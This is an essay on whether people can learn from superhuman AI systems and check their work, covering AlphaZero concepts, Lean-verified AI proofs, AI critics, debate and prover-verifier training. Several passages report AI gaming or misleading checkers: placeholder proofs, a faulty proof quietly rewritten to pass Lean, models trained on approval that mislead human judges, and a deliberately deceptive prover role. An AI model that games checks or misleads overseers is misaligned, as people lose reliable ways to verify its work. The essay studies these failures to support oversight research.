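Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, proposed a standard of this kind in 1988. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, describe his three grades. *Weak* machine learning improves with data but can't explain itself. *Strong* machine learning also puts what it has learned into symbols that people can read. *Ultra-strong* machine learning explains it well enough that people do better on new cases than they would after studying examples on their own. The measure is a simple difference:

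explanatory effect = average score after studying the machine's explanation − average score after studying examples alone

Muggleton and colleagues reported the first positive effect in 2018, in an experiment where people read logical rules that a program had learned. But the effect can be negative. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) had a program learn rules for winning noughts and crosses. They disguised the game as a contest for islands and resources, so that people would be less likely to use what they already knew. Everyone practised on nine positions and was told the right moves, and some people also saw the program's rules in words and pictures. The main comparison was between two groups of 29 people who had middling scores before training.

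When a player could win in two moves, the rule was to create two threats at once while leaving the opponent with none. People who had seen this rule did better than those who had only practised (*p* = .028). When the win took three moves, the rule had several nested conditions, and people who had seen it did worse (*p* = .005). For wins in one move, the rules made no clear difference.

The researchers explain this pattern with a *cognitive window*. An explanation does harm if it has more parts than people can take in, because they learn only fragments of it. It helps only if applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem directly. Completing a line of three is already as easy as applying any rule about it. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) traces the idea to Michie, who wrote of a "human window" of programs that people can follow. The three-move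 rule had seven clauses, while participants seemed able to handle two to four, but the researchers estimated that limit from the same experiment, so the result can't independently confirm it.

Language models could write such explanations much more cheaply than experts. In the 2025 trial, Ai and colleagues taught 144 people to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that comes closest to halving the remaining possibilities. A program learned this strategy, and language models including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet put it into words. Some participants read these explanations, some read short ones by experts, and others only practiced with feedback. The participants then chose tests to find faults in new circuits, a blockage in a system of water pipes, and a number in an ordered list.

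The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these tasks. Among the 56 people who did well on their first question, those who had read the experts' explanations did better on circuits than the others, but this came from an exploratory analysis. Language models acting as judges had preferred the model-written explanations to templates that had taught people successfully in earlier experiments. The models that wrote these explanations are now several generations old, but the mismatch suggests that grading explanations without testing learners can be misleading.

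### Finding a new idea in AlphaZero

In all these experiments, the researchers already knew what they wanted to teach. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) instead looked for chess ideas that people might not have. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games, and became much stronger than any person. It combines a neural network that judges positions with a search through possible continuations.

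For each position, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called its *activity*. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the activity varied in, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. In one late layer, they counted 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters', although the positions themselves were about equally varied. The extra directions might contain ideas that human play lacks.

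A *concept*, in this method, is a list of weights, one for each number in a layer. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find a concept, the researchers took a position where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. Let *z*⁺ be the activity at some step of the preferred line, *z*⁻ the activity at the same step of a rejected line, and *v* the weights. The researchers looked for weights that satisfied

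*v* · *z*⁺ > *v* · *z*⁻

at every step they compared, so that the concept was more present in the line AlphaZero chose. (For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.)

Suppose a layer had only three numbers, 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 2, 1 and 4 in a rejected one. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 would score the preferred line higher, at 5 against 1. Weights of 0, 0 and −1 would too, at −1 against −4. Comparisons with several rejected lines rule out many such lists of weights. Among the lists that remained, the researchers chose the one with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs. Most weights in such a list are zero, which makes it *sparse* and more likely to isolate a single idea.

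Many concepts found this way are familiar to people or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether another AI could learn each concept. They collected positions that illustrated the concept, then chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that made the same move as the later version, its teacher, in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students improved more with these positions than with random ones from AlphaZero's games, so they were learning more than good play in general. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

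The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept from the main directions in human games, and then from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. A concept that passes is unusual compared with a sample of grandmaster games, but some player may still have thought of it before.

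### Four grandmasters

The learners were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried to solve the puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for them, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeats. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

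| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 points |

The last gain seems to be a mistake, since the counts give 9 points. Together, the players went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

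In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which are normally worth less, but gets the better position because of that weakness. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from none of four to two of four. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving piece placement by exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but warn that their description may not capture it fully. The players may therefore have learned something that neither they nor the researchers could state exactly.

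The evidence that the four players learned these particular concepts is weak. Together they gave only 11 more correct answers, and the fourth player improved by a single puzzle. The published standard error for the average gain per concept (0.12 puzzles, for a gain of 0.85) also looks too small. With gains on eight concepts, losses on two and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula can't give less than about 0.3. The gain may still be more than chance, but by a much smaller margin than the published error implies.

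The study also had no control group for the grandmasters. Some of the AI students trained on random positions as a control, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions. Seeing any set of strange but strong moves might have prompted the players to look for more of them. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that elite players already search for unobvious ideas. That is plausible, but giving random puzzles to a few more grandmasters would have tested it directly. Without such a comparison, the study can't meet the ultra-strong criterion.

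An answer to these puzzles counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is so strong that its move is usually a good one, but a player who found an equally good alternative would have scored nothing. A player could also have learned to predict AlphaZero's moves without understanding the reasons for them. And even a program that beats everyone can misjudge some kinds of position, as KataGo did with rings of stones in Go. The study, which Schut and colleagues call a proof of concept, tested the grandmasters only on puzzles, so it doesn't show whether they won more games.

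### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from ordinary play. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that seemed to violate long traditions, and a free program using similar methods came out in early 2017. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' decisions had been fairly stable until then. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off about two points higher. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

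Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to AI programs, so Shin and colleagues used them as a natural comparison group. These players did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This makes it much more likely that AI caused the improvement, although military service may also have left the players less time to practise.

It is harder to tell whether players understood the new moves or copied them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo-like program much more often since 2017, which is consistent with copying. Shin and colleagues also found that newer, less conventional play was associated with better decisions, which might mean that players developed their own ideas, although moves that are new to human play can still come from a program.

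People have learned only part of what the programs can do. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human player has reached 3,900 on the Elo scale of playing strength, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. A person rated that far below the program would lose practically every game against it.

### A lesson that outlasts the teacher

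*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the comparison group that the chess study lacked. The 1,155 paid participants made ten moves through networks of links worth between −50 and 400 points. The best strategy was to accept three early losses to reach the links worth 400, which could earn up to 2,650 points in total. Players who always took the largest immediate gain could earn at most 2,000. A machine learned the best strategy in about five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

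The participants formed 30 groups of five generations each. In 15 groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. All later players were people, who watched and copied someone from the previous generation before solving new networks alone. In nine of the 15 groups with machines, people in every generation learned the machine's strategy. The other six learned it and then lost it. Fourteen of the 15 all-human groups never found the strategy.

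This is stronger evidence of teaching than the chess study provides. In the groups that started with machines, people in the last generation had never watched a machine, yet they outscored the last generation in the all-human groups. Between 30% and 50% of each generation in the groups that started with machines could also describe the strategy in writing. However, the strategy can be stated in one sentence, and the researchers designed the task around it.

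### Ideas without human names

A chess concept may be hard to put into words. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) looked for human ideas, such as control of the centre, in the activity of a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones, which they credit with the network's superior play. Accuracy also fell by 10–20% on positions from games with randomised starting positions, which suggests that the network relied partly on memorised patterns.

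Despite these results, strong programs can share some concepts with people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could accurately read many human concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. A network could start with features that people recognise and combine them in ways that people don't. Where researchers read a concept less accurately from a deep layer, the network may simply represent it in a form the test can't detect. But a tutor that relied on familiar chess terms might leave out whatever makes the program better. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching with examples instead of words.

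### A tutor that adapts to the learner

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models teach people through conversation, which lets students ask questions in a way that examples alone do not. The model would keep track of what the learner knows and misunderstands, and offer help without waiting for the right question. The learner would also form an idea of how the model works.

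A hypothetical chess tutor built on a language-model version of AlphaZero might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring. It would then introduce one unfamiliar concept, set puzzles slightly beyond what the player could solve alone, and answer questions. Researchers could test whether the player had learned the concept by asking them to recognise it in new positions, or by checking whether their rating rose.

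Kim and colleagues proposed this but did not test it on people. The circuit trial used fixed explanations, so it doesn't show that conversation would fail. Its results suggest that short explanations helped only the stronger learners, which is, if anything, a reason to adapt the teaching to each person.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge the more basic problem that models often can't explain their own behaviour accurately. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described adding numbers by the method taught in school when it had partly used a different one. Such a model could help a child with arithmetic but couldn't teach a method that only the machine uses. Kim and colleagues hope a learner could work out the method with the model by posing test cases and comparing its answers. They accept that this approach depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour, so they recommend other methods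 for detecting deception.

Evaluation would be slow, because every conversation differs and the learner's replies affect the teaching. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-in learners during development. The circuit trial gives reason for caution here too, because its AI judges preferred explanations that did not measurably help people. Simulating a student is a different task from judging an explanation, but the final test still has to involve people.

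### What may be impossible to teach

Some advantages of a strong system may never transfer to people. Schut and colleagues distinguish new knowledge and new ways of reasoning from computing power. A chess player can learn an idea from a program but can't learn to examine thousands of continuations before each move. In pilot experiments by Brinkmann and colleagues, strategies that required long, exact sequences of actions were also too complex for people to learn and pass on.

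A system's knowledge may also be spread across too many cues to teach in a short lesson. Suppose a system adds up 100 independent cues that matter equally, and a person learns to use five of them. The person's scores would have a correlation of only 0.22 with the system's. A short lesson could pass on most of the system's knowledge if five cues accounted for 90% of the variation in its scores, because someone who learned those five would reach a correlation of 0.95.

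People may be unable to learn some of what machines discover. Brinkmann and colleagues give AlphaFold as an example, because its predictions of protein shapes have not yet led to new human intuitions. Mathematicians may face the same limit when they try to understand AI-written proofs. But people can also fail to learn because the teaching is poor. Ai and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people rediscovered an efficient sorting method when the explanations came in a sequence of steps.

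The limit also depends on who is learning. In the noughts-and-crosses experiment, university students seemed able to handle rules with about four clauses, and a more mixed group only two. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they might just be able to grasp ideas that are beyond most players.

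## How can people check work they could not have done?

People who can't learn what a system knows may still be able to check what it produces. Mathematicians had to do this in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of computer code instead of a conventional paper. He said a printed version would be far too long for any person to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

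Alpöge also said he hadn't yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. Yet Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later, the communities that maintain the programming language Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. They didn't need to understand the argument or trust Claude, because Lean is also a *proof checker*.

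### How a proof checker works

Proof checkers such as Lean treat a mathematical statement as a specification and a proof as a program that meets it. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* identifies this link as the Curry–Howard correspondence and gives a simple example statement, that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself. A proof therefore has to be a procedure that takes any two even numbers, *k* + *k* and *m* + *m*, and finds a number that gives their sum when added to itself. Returning *k* + *m* works, because (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*) equals (*k* + *k*) + (*m* + *m*). Lean uses the rules of arithmetic to confirm this equality for every *k* and *m* at once.

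A long proof consists of very many such steps. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, checks each one against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if there is a gap. The lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same rules whether a proof came from a famous mathematician or from a language model that often makes things up.

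Checking a proof can be easy even when finding it was hard. In the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says a colleague sent him a 12-page AI-written answer to a 60-year-old question by the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck. Buzzard had once spent a week working on the question himself. He refused to read the answer and asked for a version in the proof assistant Lean, which another AI model produced within four hours. He then took less than five minutes to check that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, that it said what it should, and that Lean accepted the proof.

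Until recently, writing proofs in Lean took too long for most mathematicians. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn estimates that formalising a single textbook page could take days or even weeks. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify a major result by OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

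### What people still have to trust

A proof checker establishes that a proof proves the statement in the file. People still have to make sure that this is the statement they care about, that the proof doesn't assume what it should prove, and that the checker works. The people who checked the Riemann proof dealt with each of these separately:

| What could be wrong | How they checked |
|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Compared it with Mathlib's existing definition and used the proof to derive statements known to be equivalent |
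| The proof assumes something unproved | Listed its assumptions and found only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The checker has a bug | Ran several checkers, written separately and in different languages |
| The code interferes with the checking | Exported the proof to a form that can't run commands |

The definition in Mathlib is especially good evidence because it predates the proof, so neither Claude nor Alpöge could have chosen a version that was easier to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the definition. Other formal statements deserve less trust. In January 2026, a user of the Lean Zulip discussion forum examined a formal version of another famous problem and concluded that it was probably wrong (Lean Zulip, 2026). He remembered the collection it came from as mostly AI-generated.

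Hidden assumptions can be harder to notice. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes an automated attempt to write the disproof in the proof checker Lean. The attempt filled gaps with placeholders that the checker accepted but that proved nothing. Another team finished a version that assumed the two deepest results it needed without proving them. That is legitimate if the assumptions are visible, but it proves only that the disproof follows from them. By late June, an OpenAI employee had used a newer model to produce a version with no such gaps. According to the Xena Project, the model wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks, about half as many as Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, had accumulated in nine years.

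The kernel has had faults too. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes a bug that could have let the kernel accept a false proof. Carneiro found it while working on a checker for Lean written in Lean itself, and developers fixed it. Using several independent kernels makes such a bug much less dangerous, since they would all have to make the same mistake. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one independent checker took about 28 minutes to check the Riemann proof and another took about three. Two of the checkers used come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

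These precautions matter more when an AI writes the proof, because a system rewarded for passing a check may find ways to cheat it. In Lean Zulip (2025), a user recalled that when someone proposed an automatic scheme for verified proofs, other users immediately thought of several ways to cheat it.

### A correct proof and a different paper

A verified proof can also come with a written explanation that nobody has verified. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the equations physicists use for fluid motion can break down in finite time, even when the fluid starts out flowing smoothly. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof, and many readers took the proof as confirmation of the paper.

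Even when a theorem is true and Lean accepts a formal version of its proof, the original proof may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0 instead of 1. When they asked for a Lean version, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and Lean accepted the result.

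The same thing can happen whenever an AI translates a proof by revising the translation until Lean accepts it. That process doesn't reward the AI for keeping the original reasoning, and if the original proof is wrong, the AI can succeed only by changing the argument.

In the Navier–Stokes work, Bastounis and colleagues found a lemma that differed between the paper and the Lean code. The lemma uses information about one function to limit how sharply another can vary. According to the paper, four extra orders of derivative (rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on) are enough, but the closest Lean theorem requires five, so the Lean version is weaker. For another step, the Lean code has a different bound, proved by a different argument.

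None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's version of the lemma has to check it separately. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can always translate ordinary mathematical language faithfully. This result concerns the hardest possible cases, and people can still compare a particular paper with its code, as these researchers did.

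A third result led to a dispute about whether the statement that was proved matches the original problem. OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved the existence part of a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists examined the roughly one million lines of Lean and judged that the formal statement fitted the problem, although they did "not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page argument. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematician Peter Woit objects that the official description of the problem accepts this kind of existence proof only if it also establishes further properties of the theory. A proof checker can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the people who posed the problem wanted.

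### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Mathematicians accepted the Navier–Stokes result but said they had learned little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*. He complained that it didn't distinguish the important steps from the routine ones. A mathematician quoted by Fortune (2026) says people understand a result when it fits in their brain so well that they could regenerate it from the idea. By that standard, nobody yet understood the Riemann proof when the Lean community certified it.

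How much it matters that people can't understand a result depends partly on what they want to do with it. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises interviews from before the announcement, in which mathematicians considered a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could understand. Ken Ono pointed out that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the hypothesis is true. Their conclusions no longer depend on an unproved assumption, however obscure the proof is. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said such a proof would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, because researchers could then study it in pieces.

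Mathematicians have also long accepted partial understanding. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Buzzard says that a paper may have 20 authors who each understand their own part, and that this is fine. In 1976, computers checked the many cases in the proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, and mathematicians came to accept the proof.

Others think such a proof would miss the purpose of mathematics. In the same interviews, Jordan Ellenberg said he would not count a Lean proof that no one could read as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, divides mathematical work into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and building it into theory and teaching. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports his view that AI and Lean speed up the first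 two stages but can't handle the rest alone. In an October lecture, he said that continuing to blindly pursue only problem-solving is "actively harmful" to mathematics. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) goes further and treats what machines now produce as the residue of mathematical work, which people had mistaken for its product.

Park makes a more practical case for understanding. If people stop training mathematicians because machines can prove theorems, fewer people will be able to notice when a formal statement does not match the intended question. This is persuasive, because every row of the table above required someone with that training. But it supports keeping enough experts to examine statements and assumptions, which is a weaker demand than having someone understand every proof.

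The two sides may also disagree less once people have studied these proofs. Daniel Litt, another of the mathematicians interviewed, distinguishes proofs that are badly explained from proofs too complex for anyone to absorb in a lifetime. Some AI proofs belong to the first group. In October, OpenAI published a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page. Nine mathematicians also simplified and improved the Erdős disproof in a companion paper published the day OpenAI announced the disproof.

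It is too early to say which group the Riemann proof belongs to. In his announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he expects others to simplify it massively. Formal proofs are usually longer than human ones anyway, by a ratio called the *de Bruijn factor* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). But Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of several advanced areas of modern number theory. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote a guide to it, partly with AI. The second version, released two days after the proof, was 265 pages long, and a central step still rested on 13 assumptions that the guide didn't prove. Tao says the four-colour theorem still has no conceptually clear proof after 50 years, so a much simpler proof of the Riemann hypothesis may not come soon either.

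### What a verified program guarantees

Programmers can use the same tools to prove facts about software. A program that reads 32 bytes of input has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, so testers can try only a tiny fraction, while a proof can cover them all. However, the proof guarantees only what the theorem states.

An AI-written version of zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, shows how to read such a guarantee. In March 2026, slides by de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, said that a general-purpose AI had converted zlib to Lean and proved the code correct "for every possible input". The theorem itself appears in slides from de Moura's talk in May:

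decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*, if *data* is smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes

The proof covers every file below about one gigabyte, at every compression level, but no larger files. It also doesn't cover a compressed file that an attacker has made by hand, because the theorem is only about files that this program compressed. It doesn't show that the program makes files smaller, since a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy the same equation. And it applies to the Lean version, not the original C code that most computers run. The program also passed zlib's test suite, which covers some of what the theorem leaves out.

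Security proofs have similar limits. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. One proof shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Attackers often use memory errors to take over computers, so the proof is valuable. But the test programs were single-threaded (they did one thing at a time). And a program with no memory errors can still accept the wrong password or send private data to the wrong person.

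In a comment on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, a reader points out that formal verification can show programmers whether they built what they specified, but not whether they specified the right thing. This problem becomes harder to manage when an AI also writes the specification. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that study a program, decide what it ought to do, and prove that it does so. They produced more than 1,200 theorems about three programs and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. Finding the bugs is useful no matter who wrote the specifications, but anyone relying on the theorems as a guarantee has to read them.

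### Checking by parts

Most work people give to AI systems has no formal definition of success. For example, nobody can write in a proof language like Lean what makes a treatment plan or a market report good. But people can split such work into parts that are easier to judge than the whole.

Mathematicians use a *blueprint* to check proofs they could not have written. It lists every statement in a proof and shows how the statements depend on each other. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how volunteers with a few free hours at the weekend could each take on one piece of a large theorem. Someone checking an AI's report could likewise list its claims and trace which ones support the conclusion. Suppose the report makes 20 independent claims, each 99% likely to be right. There is an 18% chance that at least one is wrong. If exactly one is wrong, someone who checks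 five claims at random has only a 25% chance of finding it. But if the conclusion depends on only five claims, they can check those five and ignore the rest.

The best evidence from human studies comes from programming. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen et al., 2024) had an AI split its own flawed solutions into smaller pieces, chosen so that people could repair them quickly. With this help, non-experts solved 33.3% more problems, worked 3.3 times as fast, and matched unassisted experts. Programs suit this method because each piece has a definite job and people can test it.

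Splitting work into parts and checking each one works less well when a fault is visible only across several parts. Every claim in a report may be true while the report misses a detail that appears only when someone combines several sources. The strongest models now tend to make this kind of mistake.

### AI critics

An AI critic reads another system's work and points out possible errors, so that a person has to judge only the criticism. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise code. For naturally occurring errors in AI-written code, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of paid human programmers 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working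 with it made fewer false reports than the critic alone and caught about as many bugs.

When the system under review makes fewer errors, a larger share of a critic's reports are false, and the same is true of a user's own suspicions. Whether the critic is still useful then depends on how quickly a person can dismiss the false reports.

A criticism is easiest to judge when it comes with evidence. At a workshop in July 2026, an AI tool gave Buzzard an explicit counterexample to a claim in an AI-written text, an error he had missed when he read it. He pointed out that a counterexample is much more powerful than a remark that the argument is hard to follow. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare parts of the Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code, and in about three minutes it found a mismatch and cited the page and lines. They had told it that they suspected a problem, which might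 make a model more likely to report one, but the citations let them check the result by hand.

### Debate

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Suppose one system says a long contract allows early cancellation and the other says it doesn't. The first cites clause 12 and the second replies that clause 30 overrides it, so the judge has to read only those two clauses. The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If so, each system does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would exploit anything false.

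Early studies of debate with human judges gave mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that showing people one short argument for each of two answers didn't help them answer difficult reading questions. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, people acted as the debaters and could reply to each other over several rounds. Judges who hadn't read the story chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single expert, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

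These are large gains, but the debaters' advantage was that they had read the story and the judges hadn't. They could also quote passages that the judges knew to be genuine. A quotation can settle a question about a story much more easily than it can show whether an unfamiliar proof or diagnosis is right.

Later, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19. People were about 10% more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one. Engels and colleagues (2025) used AI systems in every role to study how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows. When the stronger system led by 400 Elo points, enough to win about ten games in 11, the weaker side succeeded in 52% of debates but only about 10% of attempts to catch deliberately flawed code.

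A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long that neither the opponent nor the judge can find the faulty step. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a version of debate in which one system splits a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that, under certain conditions, an honest system can win without much more computing power than its opponent. One condition is that the answer must not depend on tiny changes in those estimates, and nobody has shown how often real questions meet it.

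### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Developers can also train a system to produce work that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems. They trained a strong model in two roles, rewarding the helpful role for correct solutions that a small checking model accepted and the deceptive role for wrong solutions that fooled the checker. They then retrained the checker on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. The checker learned to catch subtler mistakes, and the helpful role learned to write solutions that the checker could follow.

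People with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions as training went on, although the training used only an AI checker. They became less accurate at checking the deceptive ones. A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than one trained with this method.

Training a system directly to please human judges can instead make its errors harder for them to catch. In another 2024 study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the answers. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted incorrect answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. Zhu and colleagues' 2026 experiments with AI judges suggest the same problem. A checker that improves along with the system seems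 essential, but people can't be retrained after every round.

### When checking is easier than doing

All of these methods need checking to be easier than doing the work, and whether it is easier can vary within a single task. In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial functions that dates from 1939. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* explains that their counterexample was remarkably simple but hard to find among an enormous number of possibilities. If they had claimed that no counterexample existed, nobody could have confirmed the claim by checking an example.

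The same difference appears in ordinary work. A lawyer can check fairly quickly that every case in an AI's memo exists and supports the point it is cited for. To check that the memo hasn't missed an important case, she would have to search the case law herself, which may take as long as writing the memo. As in the maze experiments, she is likely to do the easy checks and may then feel sure about the whole memo.

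The check must also test what people want from the work. A system trained to pass a check tends to do so in the easiest way, as ChatGPT did when it turned a faulty proof into a different, valid one. That did no harm to anyone who only wanted to know whether the theorem was true. But if a hospital accepted any AI-written discharge letter whose statements all matched the patient's record, it would accept a letter that left out the patient's penicillin allergy.

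## Is an explanation owed when the system is right more often than people are?

Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation because an AI system predicts that a tumour will spread. The system's record is better than hers, but neither she nor the patient can say what led to the prediction, and nobody can verify it in time. Some philosophers think the record is reason enough to act. Others think the patient is also entitled to an explanation, and the law now gives people a right to reasons for some kinds of decision.

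### The case for accuracy alone

Doctors relied on treatments they couldn't explain long before AI. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London uses these examples to argue that whether a method works matters more to patients than whether their doctor knows why. His best-known line is that, without evidence of some compensating benefit, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) quote it in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, but disagree with him.

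Requiring an explanation can lead to more errors. If a hospital chooses an explainable system that is right 93% of the time over an opaque one that is right 95% of the time, it will give 200 more wrong results for every 10,000 patients. Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing far more tissue than necessary because they relied on a plausible theory of how the disease spread. It took clinical trials to show that less drastic operations worked as well.

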